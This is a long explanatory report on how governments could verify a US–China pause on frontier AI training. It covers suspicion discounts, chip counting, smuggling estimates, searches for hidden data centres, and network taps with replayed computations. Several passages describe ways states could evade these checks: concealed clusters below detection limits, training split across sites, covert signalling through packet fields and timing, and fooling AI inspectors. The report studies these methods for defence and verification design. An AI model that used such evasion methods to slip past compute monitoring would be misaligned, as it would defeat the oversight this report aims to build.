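# Verifying a long AI pause: how better detection could change what governments fear from a rival's secret work

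## What a verified AI pause is and why suspicion lowers its value

A verified AI pause is an agreement between governments to stop training more capable frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), with a way for each government to check that the others have stopped. Existing models stay in use. No governments have made such an agreement, but researchers have drafted versions in some detail. The drafts begin with the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place.

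Distrust is the main difficulty. A government that halts its own work gives up a chance to lead, and it may also fall far behind if its rival continues in secret. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement, without relying on its word. A pause's value to a government depends partly on how good that evidence is.

### Training, inference and compute

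Developers train an AI model by running a very large body of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A frontier training run uses thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, while running one copy of the finished model takes only a few chips. A pause stops the training of more capable models but allows inference on existing ones.

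Compute means calculating capacity. Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it, abbreviated FLOP. They often measure hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a thousand of them would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations, and sixteen would need about five years.

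Proposals for a pause centre on compute because outsiders can count chips. Algorithms and datasets are harder to track because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and without leaving much trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development needs thousands of them, and that their supply chain is concentrated.

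Algorithms matter as well as compute, because better ones let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a pause, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start would take 10^22 a little over four years later. A limit on chips that doesn't cover research therefore becomes less effective over time, and a breakthrough would speed up the decline.

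### Two designs

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. The scenario centres on an agreement called Plan A. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040.

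Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. This is feasible because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them and only a few factories make them. The governments also trace existing chips, and the forecasters expect them to find 98.5 per cent. All of these chips go into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. In the early 2030s training speeds up again under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together. They stop raising it around 2035, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts, and set those systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend. Progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040. Alexander says that date was chosen for narrative flow,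 and that the alignment work should have until 2100 if it needs that long. There would be no world regulator. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, governments would stay in charge of the companies on their own soil, and all of them would be able to check on one another.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a halt that comes sooner and may last for decades. Their draft treaty bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 by their figures. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. The treaty also forbids research that would advance AI towards superintelligence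 or make the agreement harder to verify. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, oversees the treaty. The restrictions stay until alignment research has a track record of several years of success, and Scher and colleagues think five years might well be too short.

The timing of the halt changes what inspectors have to look for. The MIRI draft places the halt before anyone has trained a model that could automate AI research, so that inspectors can concentrate on training. Scher and colleagues argue that once such a model exists, governments also have to control inference, because running the model could yield better algorithms, and that these controls are more invasive. Under Plan A, such models would be in daily use during the pause, so inspectors would have to know what the permitted systems are working on, as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

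### Where politics stands in late 2026

No government backs either design. The closest thing to a public demand for the necessary tools is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released in July 2026 and now signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They say competitive pressure between companies and between countries keeps anyone from slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both officially endorsed the statement. As Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories want a pause to be possible later and are not calling for one now.

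Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, and neither text contains anything about limits or inspections. On 12 November they were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. The White House also signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Mascellino (2026),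 in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary.

In November the companies separately went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed American legislation with audits, evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the same essay he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on these limits together and would have to show adequate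 safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

None of this is a verified agreement between states. A company can reverse a voluntary delay at any time, and a six-week delay at Anthropic gives the Chinese government no evidence about other American AI work and the US government no evidence about Chinese AI work.

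### The covert-activity discount

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is one that any government would bring to a negotiation, and a little algebra makes it precise. Suppose a government scores each possible outcome, with zero standing for an open race without any agreement. Let C be the value of a pause that both sides keep. Let S be the value of pausing while the rival advances unseen, which will usually be negative, since a one-sided halt is worse than racing. Let q be the probability that the rival is in fact advancing unseen. The pause is then worth

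(1 − q)C + qS

or, rearranged, C − q(C − S). The covert-activity discount is the share of C that suspicion takes away:

q(C − S) / C

Suppose C is 100 and S is −300. A 5 per cent chance of secret work then lowers the value of the pause to 80, a discount of 20 per cent. At a 25 per cent chance, the discount reaches 100 per cent and the government might as well race. The break-even probability is C/(C − S), so it falls as the feared loss grows. A government that believes a secret lead in AI would be decisive might put S at −1,900, and then a 5 per cent suspicion cancels the entire value of the pause. A small chance of cheating that negotiators might tolerate in a trade deal could therefore sink an agreement about AI.

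Better detection helps by lowering q. Keeping a secret project (frontier development hidden from the other parties) small and slow also helps, by raising S. If the worst such a project could do were −100 instead of −300, the same 5 per cent suspicion would reduce the pause's value by 10 per cent.

The discount also depends on how dangerous a government thinks AI itself is. Suppose it comes to believe that an open race is 100 points worse than it had thought. Since the race is the zero of the scale, C rises to 200. Even if S stays at −300, because a hidden project brings its own dangers, the discount at 5 per cent suspicion falls from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent. A government that fears losing control of AI can therefore accept weaker verification than one that fears only coming second. Much of the disagreement about whether a pause is feasible is about these values more than about the reliability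 of inspection.

Each government has its own q, and complying does not by itself lower the other's. Scher and colleagues expect that if countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China would assume the United States was hiding some, and vice versa, which could undermine the whole agreement. They also expect leaders to weigh, as in the formula, the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the treaty against the risk of quitting and building it themselves. A complying country therefore has its own reason to want effective inspection of its data centres, because without it the rival may leave.

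### The patience factor

The discount applies to the value of a pause in a given year, but a long pause brings benefits over many years, and governments give next year's benefits less weight than this year's. The patience factor, δ (delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to next year's payoff. It combines patience with the chance that the agreement survives the year. If a government values a guaranteed benefit next year at 95 per cent of the same benefit today, and gives the agreement a 90 per cent chance of lasting until then, δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855.

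A pause worth V in each year that it lasts has a total value of V + δV + δ²V + …, or V/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.855, the total is about 6.9V. If the pause's yearly chance of survival rose from 90 to 98 per cent, the total would be about 14.5V.

The covert-activity discount and the patience factor are easy to confuse, partly because game theorists call δ the "discount factor". A high covert-activity discount is bad for a pause, while a high patience factor is normally good for one. Suspicion can also affect both at once, since a government that thinks its rival is cheating will probably expect the treaty to break down. The difference is whether the treaty still stands. Secret cheating under a standing treaty belongs in q, while an open end to the treaty, whether through a change of government, a war or a public accusation of cheating, belongs in δ. A government would therefore still apply the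 covert-activity discount even if it were perfectly patient and the treaty were unbreakable, and its patience factor would still be below 1 even if it were quite sure of its rival's honesty.

The patience factor multiplies the yearly value of the pause, so its effect depends on the covert-activity discount. When the discount is below 100 per cent, a longer horizon makes the pause more attractive, but when it is above 100 per cent, the yearly value is negative and a patient government has more reason to leave than an impatient one.

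The phrase "political discount factor" is not a standard term in game theory or arms control, and it could refer to either quantity.

### What inspectors would have to check

A rival could advance in secret by three routes, and verification divides accordingly.

A government could keep undeclared chips in a hidden building or scattered among small sites. Preventing this means accounting for all AI chips, both existing ones and those leaving the factories.

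A government could also cheat at a declared data centre, which it has reported to the other parties and opened to monitoring. The chips are where they should be, but an operator who claims to be serving customers with an existing model may be training a new one. Inspectors therefore have to establish what the chips are computing, preferably without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets.

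A government could also make progress with few chips, through people and ideas. Scher and colleagues would ban the relevant research and check the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They base this on an estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Plan A relies much more on openness about research. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers who can share ideas freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted only cleared researchers to know about advanced methods, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then have the efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. Kokotajlo was open to stricter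 rules if the political will appeared, but thought that limits on speech would damage public judgement of AI's risks.

A government's q has to cover all the routes together. If inspectors cut the chance of undetected cheating to 2 per cent on each of three independent routes, the chance of undetected cheating on at least one would still be nearly 6 per cent. With C at 100 and S at −300, that would reduce the pause's value by almost a quarter.

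## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centres

A secret project needs AI chips, and only a few factories make them. To prevent the use of undeclared chips, governments would establish how many AI chips exist, count the ones they can locate, and search for the rest. The number missing limits how large a secret project could be. In the covert-activity discount, a good count mostly raises S, the value of pausing while the rival cheats, because it limits the harm cheating can do. It does less to lower q, the probability of cheating, because missing chips may be in a hidden laboratory, may have been scrapped, or may only reflect a clerical error.

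*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) "Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" means making sure every new chip goes into a monitored facility. "Detecting hidden capacity" means finding existing chips that nobody has declared. "Preventing escape from the control regime" means making sure monitored chips are not used for forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the policies in eight published proposals under these headings and found that monitored chips had received most of the attention. They expect enforcement to fail first at detecting hidden capacity.

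### Building the inventory

The count would begin with production. At almost every stage in making an AI chip, one to three companies do nearly all the work. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory and processor. Each finished chip therefore appears in several companies' records, which auditors can compare. If a chip model uses six stacks of memory and the memory makers shipped six million stacks for it, the packaging plants should have made about a million chips. If the plants reported only 900,000, they would have to account for the rest of the memory.

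China's own chips have to be counted separately, because Huawei designs them and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. American auditors would need access to SMIC's records, just as Chinese auditors would need access to Nvidia's and TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each measure works and don't consider how the United States and China would check one another's enforcement.

Sales records can trace AI chips from the factory to the first buyer, but the chips are harder to trace after that because buyers can resell them. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A's chip rules, American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to identify their customers and to show that those customers identify theirs, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Plan A would also require factories, buyers and data centres to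 register with the government and be inspected, and buyers would need permission to resell.

Each government would then declare what it has when it joins the agreement. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the limit of 16 H100e applies to a cluster's memory as well as its computing capacity. Three ordinary eight-chip servers exceed the limit, whether they are in one building or in separate places joined by fast enough connections. The drafters wanted a limit high enough that private individuals would almost never break it by accident, but low enough that nobody could easily assemble a large training run from exempt clusters. A declaration is useful even from a dishonest government, because any cluster above the limit that is missing from it is a breach, whatever the chips are computing.

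Inspectors would compare the declaration with the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method and a high-tech one. In the low-tech method, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors.

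The high-tech method checks roughly where a chip is. Servers at known places around the world send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method is only as trustworthy as the protection of that key, since anyone who stole it could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better security before governments can rely on this. The method would also require new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one. It discloses only a chip's general location and doesn't require anyone to enter the building, but in a pause that began soon, people would have to do most of the counting.

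Once the starting inventory exists, inspectors have to keep it up to date. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Governments would normally refuse any transfer outside the system, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track. If this worked perfectly, the hidden stock could never grow, and inspectors would need to search only for chips that a party hadn't declared at the start.

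The accounting for each country comes down to a subtraction:

hidden chips = (made + imported) − (exported + scrapped) − counted by inspectors

Careful inspection makes the last term, the count of chips a country shows inspectors, almost exact, but it does not reduce errors in the other terms. If nobody knows how many chips the country imported, nobody can tell how many are unaccounted for, however accurate that count is.

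*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, examines the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued servers at the company's sites that held the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips is a strong reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the missing chips went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

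### How much of the world's stock is traceable

Even without a treaty, outsiders can already work out who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips. Using Epoch AI's public data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in existence, or 78 per cent, can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed as being in China, with no owner identified. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect further work to identify most of these owners too, leaving roughly a million chips, or about 5 per cent, unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

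It is easier to identify who owns AI chips than where they are. The data centres that Epoch AI has individually catalogued hold only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. A determined government could find more, because Epoch AI included only large sites that it could confirm through permits, company documents and satellite images. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, say that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures may well be right, because most chips could be in buildings that their owners could easily declare but outsiders have not yet catalogued.

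The public data are also biased towards large companies that publish accounts and announce their construction projects, and these are the owners least likely to be running a secret project. Inspectors therefore couldn't assume that the unknown 5 per cent of the world's chips resembles the other 95.

### What smuggling shows about the starting point

American export controls have barred the most advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. They give a fair idea of how many chips escape controls imposed without the other side's cooperation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

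The analysts estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, they listed indictments and press investigations alleging that chips had left legal trade in 2024 and 2025, which covered about 282,000 H100e in total. They lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may have ended up elsewhere, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by a plausible volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors, which gave a median of about 700,000. They ran the calculations many times with random values for every uncertain input and combined the two results, giving more weight to the export side because indictments contain definite quantities.

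The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of it has been detected, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 H100e of the alleged shipments arrived, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies a true total of 250,000, while a rate of 10 per cent implies two million. The evidence does not show which is closer. The known cases are also a narrow sample. Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro account for almost nine-tenths of the compute on the export-side list. Before those two cases were discovered, the same method would have started from a far smaller number.

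Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent of one another. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. But Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100e, also started from the CNAS figure. A more independent check would be to estimate how much compute China's AI companies need to train and serve the models they offer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate of that kind with a count of chips from every source, and describes the size of China's stock as an unanswered question.

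The smuggling estimate matters for a pause mainly because it shows how poorly one government knows the other's stock of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Adding the range for smuggled chips gives a total of roughly 1.5 to 2.8 million, without allowing for error in the 1.2 million figure. If China had joined an agreement at that point and declared 1.5 million, and inspectors had found them all, American analysts still would not have known whether China was hiding none or as many as 1.3 million more.

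The Chinese government could include smuggled chips in its declaration, since the smugglers' customers are mostly hiding them from American export officials. Negotiators could encourage this by promising that nobody would face penalties for chips that appear on the first list. Inspectors could then match those chips against exporters' records and learn how much smuggling had gone unnoticed, which Epoch AI had to guess. Epoch AI also left out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. An inventory would list those under the country where they are located, so a treaty with only two members could miss them.

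### Searching for buildings

If a count of AI chips comes up short, the next step is to look for the missing ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods by what they require of the suspected country. National technical means, such as satellites, need little or no access to the country, inspections need its approval, and a third group works only if there are rules about the chips themselves. The distinction matters most in a search for undeclared sites, because a cheating government has a strong reason to refuse inspections.

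Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and above 5 to 10 megawatts (MW) the economical way to remove it is with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A facility with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Below 5 to 10 MW, operators can use air-cooled units that many other businesses also have.

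Koopmanschap and Barten worked through four sizes of facility. Their findings for buildings that nobody has tried to hide are roughly as follows.

| Size of facility | Power draw | What satellite images show | What electricity records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | about 100 MW | A large site that analysts can find reliably | A very large, steady load |
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | Cooling equipment out of proportion to the building | A steady load that stands out, though factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones |
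| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | A load like that of a hospital or cold store |
| 100 H100e | about 100 kW | Air conditioning like that of many commercial buildings | A load within the normal range of millions of businesses |

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is weaker than its frequent use suggests. It comes mainly from software that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 to recognize data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a threshold, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW to show where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The change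 in cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect detection rates to drop somewhere near 10 MW, but it doesn't establish a sharp cutoff.

Electricity records can also help investigators find data centres. A data centre's consumption is high and hardly varies between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators can narrow their list further by combining these records with overhead imagery than by using either alone, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity or use it at unusual times. But the records belong to the utilities, so outsiders need cooperation from the country they are checking.

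The number of candidates also rises steeply as facilities get smaller. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, two researchers on AI infrastructure, estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 MW, which they thought was probably an undercount. They estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre above 10 MW. Visiting all those above 0.1 MW would be a huge undertaking, and that estimate excludes hospitals, cold stores and factories, which have much the same outward signs.

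Other methods fill some of the gaps. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they need permission to fly over it. Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions can help with underground sites, but they must be placed nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little about training, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside the facility. Building permits, purchase records, whistleblowers and intelligence sources can point to a site that sensors miss, although a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer documents. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged seabed data centres a comparatively unlikely but not negligible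 way to evade a treaty.

Counting chips and finding data centres are easier when the owner isn't trying to hide them. If a state is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. In *Is a pause enforceable*, an online summary of the paper, they concluded more hopefully that a pause looks enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100e. A reader responded by quoting their passage about concealment. The 10,000 figure applies to data centres whose owners don't care whether they are found, so it is a poor guide for a government that suspects a rival of hiding one.

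### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten's argument depends on what happens as the compute needed for a violation falls. Better algorithms lower it, and better chips fit the same compute into a smaller building. These changes weaken monitoring of declared chips the least, because inspectors check each chip separately. A violation that once took 100,000 chips doesn't escape them just because it now takes 1,000. However, more actors become capable of a violation, and the checks cost more.

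Tracking new chips holds up fairly well for the same reason. Diverting a few chips is easier than diverting many, but inspectors still follow each chip from the factory, and the method doesn't stop working at any particular cluster size. Secret chip factories would become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even then a factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

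The search for hidden data centres has no such protection, because a smaller building has a weaker signature and more lookalikes. If the computing power needed for a violation falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a violation that needed 100,000 H100e at the start of a pause would need 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four. A ban on algorithmic research might slow the trend, though nobody knows by how much.

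From its first day, the MIRI draft sets a ceiling of 16 H100e, more than 600 times smaller than the facilities that satellites reliably find. Even a site of 1,000 H100e, which is large enough for a forbidden training run, is well below the 10 MW detection limit. Satellites couldn't enforce such a ceiling, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the chip inventory.

Scher and Thiergart had already drawn that conclusion in 2024, when they recommended tracking chips over looking for secret data centres. They cited the difficulty of the search, and also that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together. A government that looks only for large buildings would then miss the project even if each of its methods worked as well as expected.

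The weakness of the search for hidden data centres matters only to the extent that the inventory is incomplete, because a hidden data centre would need unrecorded chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically sufficient today because the supply chain is so concentrated and governments could halt production in the worst case. However, they set aside legal, commercial and political obstacles. The concentration makes control possible, but it was already in place when, by Epoch AI's figures, smugglers obtained several hundred thousand H100e under rules that officials enforced unevenly. A stricter system would track new chips better, but it couldn't recover the ones already missing, which the search would have to find.

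### Plan A's 98.5 per cent

Given this record, Plan A's expectation that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips is ambitious. Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as power plants produce, and that governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. With full access to those records, governments would certainly improve on the 78 per cent of chips that public data can trace to an owner. Whether they would reach 98.5 per cent depends on how many of the chips that changed hands after the first sale they could find.

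The 98.5 per cent figure appears to come from the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes beneath *Additional research for Plan A*, a July 2026 post from the AI Futures Project. The supplement estimates, with an 80 per cent interval, that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the deal starts "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, there is about a one in ten chance that more than 1.4 per cent is diverted. The 98.5 per cent figure is therefore close to the cautious end of the range, and it still depends on several assumptions.

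Plan A depends partly on the United States carrying out its policies competently, by inspecting factories, registering buyers and controlling resale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 3 per cent of world compute was smuggled under the looser rules of the past few years, with an interval from a little over 1 per cent to about 7. That median is twice the share that Plan A would leave unlocated. The comparison is imperfect because smuggled chips could still be declared, but it suggests that Plan A relies on much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

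The forecasters also assume that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. By the end of 2025, smugglers had already been operating for longer than that. They were supplying commercial customers, but a government that later decided to cheat could leave some of the smuggled chips off its list. Those chips would add to whatever it diverted in the final year.

Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit, but the supplement's range refers to the world's compute. Epoch AI's figures put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 9 per cent at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 1.4 per cent of the world's compute is about 15 per cent of China's, and American auditors might be seeing only 85 per cent of the Chinese stock. The world total is the better measure for comparing a secret project with the open ones,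 but China's own total is more useful for judging whether its declaration is honest. By that measure, Plan A's inventory is much less complete than it sounds.

A small share can also be a large number of chips. The supplement's median was 1.5 million H100e when the reader quoted it, before subtracting chips that investigators might find later. That is more than twice Epoch AI's median for all chips smuggled into China through 2025, because the scenario's agreement starts when the world has many more chips. If the stock keeps growing until a deal is signed, inspectors will have to find a higher percentage of it to keep the number of hidden chips the same.

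Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing their analysis. They remain substantially uncertain and think further work could improve the analysis a good deal. Some of the practical work could begin before any treaty. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, observes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that checks designed for export controls could later help monitor an international AI agreement, provided that officials investigate the discrepancies those checks reveal. Each year of reliable records before a pause would reduce the number of chips whose history inspectors have to reconstruct when it starts.

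## Recording and re-running what declared data centres compute

Even a perfect count of the declared AI chips doesn't show whether they are doing inference or training. Metering their electricity isn't conclusive either, because software can vary how much power the chips draw. One experimenter had an AI model write a training program whose power consumption, plotted over time, traced the outline of a reclining man.

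*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre's chips and later re-running a random sample of the computations. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, published the design as a working draft and asked readers to find its mistakes. The design involves a prover, who owns the data centre, and a verifier, who wants evidence of what the data centre is doing. In a mutual pause, each government would be the prover at home and the verifier abroad, so each would want a system that exposes a rival's hidden training without giving away its own model weights, research methods or customers' data.

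Cankaya assumes that both parties are states with the world's best hackers and the full cooperation of their own companies, but also that each wants to keep any cheating secret. This makes them easier to defend against than an attacker who doesn't mind exposure and can try again after every failure, because they can't risk failing even once.

### Taps and fingerprints

Guards, cameras and sensors must first make sure that data can enter or leave only through the monitored cables. For inference, engineers could enclose a few hundred chips at a time. The very fast links between those chips would stay inside the enclosure, and the cables crossing its boundary would carry mostly prompts, answers and files. Each of these cables would have a network tap, which copies whatever passes through. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records for regulators and the police.

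The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string that a public formula calculates from the data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the data stay in the prover's building. If the prover later alters the data, they will no longer match the hashes. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because it fixes the prover's records in advance without revealing them.

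*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of keeping the records for a data centre with 100,000 H100-generation chips. It assumes that each chip produces 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a second. If each token left the data centre in its own 200-byte wrapper, as happens in some chatbot services, the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost roughly €22.5 million at early-2026 prices, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and less wasteful wrapping could shrink the volume by orders of magnitude.

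A hash of a very short message can reveal the message. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so a verifier who received a separate hash for every token could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip of the kind Bitcoin miners use could, in a month, recover any meaningful run of text shorter than about seven tokens. Hashing ten tokens together, or a hundred packets of data, prevents this.

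A prover could also hide messages in the packaging of the data, which the hashes don't cover. Every internet connection has a port number, and someone who chose between two port numbers a thousand times a second could pass about 10 megabytes a day. The time between packets can also carry a code. Cankaya and colleagues therefore combine the tap with an "active warden", a filter that overwrites the fields a sender can freely choose with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could use them to signal, so each party's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden combines the two.

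### From a random challenge to a verdict

The taps run all the time, but the verifier checks only a sample of the traffic, and does so later. The prover keeps a manifest, a list of claims about the hashed traffic. In one entry, the prover might claim that a certain range of hashes covers the answer to a certain customer's request. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice to an evaluation facility, a small group of isolated computers inside the data centre. The choice travels over a one-way cable, so nothing can leave through it.

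The prover must then supply the data behind the chosen hashes and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. The facility's computers recalculate the hashes and check the manifest's description. They then replay the computation by giving the recorded prompt to the declared model and seeing whether it produces the recorded answer. If it does, they check whether the computation follows the agreement's rules, for example that the model is on an approved list. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for harder questions, such as what a customer was using the model for, though how to stop a clever prover from fooling them is an open problem. Since the prover has to keep its records, the verifier can check old ones again with better software, so a cheater would have to deceive inspection programs that nobody has written yet.

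The facility releases only the hashes it checked, unless it finds a violation, in which case it can also point to the hashes of the suspicious data. A prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a false claim or a technical fault, and the two governments would need an agreed procedure for finding out which.

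### Doing without a trusted chip

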